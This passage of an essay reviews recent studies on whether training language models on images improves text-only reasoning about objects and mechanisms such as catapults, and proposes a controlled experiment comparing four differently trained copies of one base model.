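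Experience matters more when a description leaves out what someone needs to know. A sailor can feel that a knot is about to slip by tugging on it, but may never have put that feeling into words. A text-only model could generate good advice for A, such as testing the rope with a heavier load first, but it couldn't assess the knot itself. Still images might not help much either.

### Do images help with text about objects?

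*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) makes one of the closest comparisons. In a controlled experiment, a model trained only on text retrieved facts about objects almost entirely by their position in the list, a method that becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. The researchers then trained it further, first with images only and then with a mix of images and text, using no more than eight objects at a time in either stage. Its accuracy on text-only questions outside the range of its training rose from 37.2 to 69.5 percent.

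An improvement of that size on text alone is good evidence that images can change how a model binds things together, but it doesn't show that images are necessary. Objects in a picture have no word order, so a model that looks things up by their place in a list has to use another method. Text that describes the same objects in many different orders might have a similar effect.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with vision from models' internal activity made them worse at spatial tasks in text, but not at logical ones. The models were therefore using something related to images even when given no images. In some of them, however, training with images had only amplified an existing structure. Those models may have learned the structure from text but not relied on it until they were trained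 with images.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines more directly whether models trained on images do better than comparable models without that training on text tasks where picturing the scene should help. According to its title, the image-trained models fail to use their visual representations for text, though a further round of training on a model's own outputs can help. It also cites a study in which models did better on mathematics problems presented as text alone than as images or as both.

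Learning from images doesn't guarantee that a model understands mechanics either. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) showed six open models a picture of one measurement, such as how far a block had slid, and asked about a new trial. Each model had to answer if it had enough information, or choose the cheapest experiment that would settle the question. The best model made both decisions correctly for only 5.9 percent of pairs of images. Some models misread the measurements or got the physics wrong, while others failed to follow the required format.

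Three of the eight models in BesiegeField's main test, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder, work only with text. When the models built catapults from modules and revised them, these three averaged 3.9 units, and so did the five models that had also learned from images. With a single draft, both groups averaged 2.6 units. Gemini's catapults threw much farther than any text model's, but three of the other four image-trained models did worse than the text models' average. The models differ in size, developer and later training, and each average comes from only a few machines, so these results can't rule out a benefit from images. They do make it unlikely that learning from images is the main difference between good and bad catapult designers.

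### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons tests models on a mechanism while varying only their training data. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) compared models trained on images, on language and on both, but tested them on the properties of single objects, such as a rose being red and smelling sweet. Studying the catapult requires a similar comparison that tests models on parts that act on one another.

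Researchers could start with one base model, trained on text from before chatbots were common, and give four copies of it different further training:

- more text, including physics and building instructions
- images and videos of objects, with captions
- text in which the model proposes simple machines and a simulator reports what they do
- both the images and the simulator's reports

The researchers should give each copy the same amount of computation, repeat every run with several random seeds, and leave catapults and similar devices out of the training data. All four copies would then read the same plain descriptions of unfamiliar machines and answer questions in words about how the parts connect, what happens after release and how to improve the throw. The researchers should also intervene on each copy's internal record of the parts to check whether the copy uses it.

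If Bender and Koller are right about the catapult, the copy given more text should fail where at least one of the others succeeds. If all four copies keep track of the parts equally well but only those that used the simulator can predict the throw, the lack of experience with consequences would matter more than the lack of pictures. If all four succeed equally, that would be strong evidence against the claim that text can't teach what a builder needs.

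Han and colleagues trained 105 models with 3 billion parameters, so a large laboratory could afford the experiment. But if the models all failed equally, the result would be hard to interpret, because models of that size may be too weak to follow an eight-part description however they are trained. The researchers would first have to find a size at which a model can reliably reason about a seesaw.
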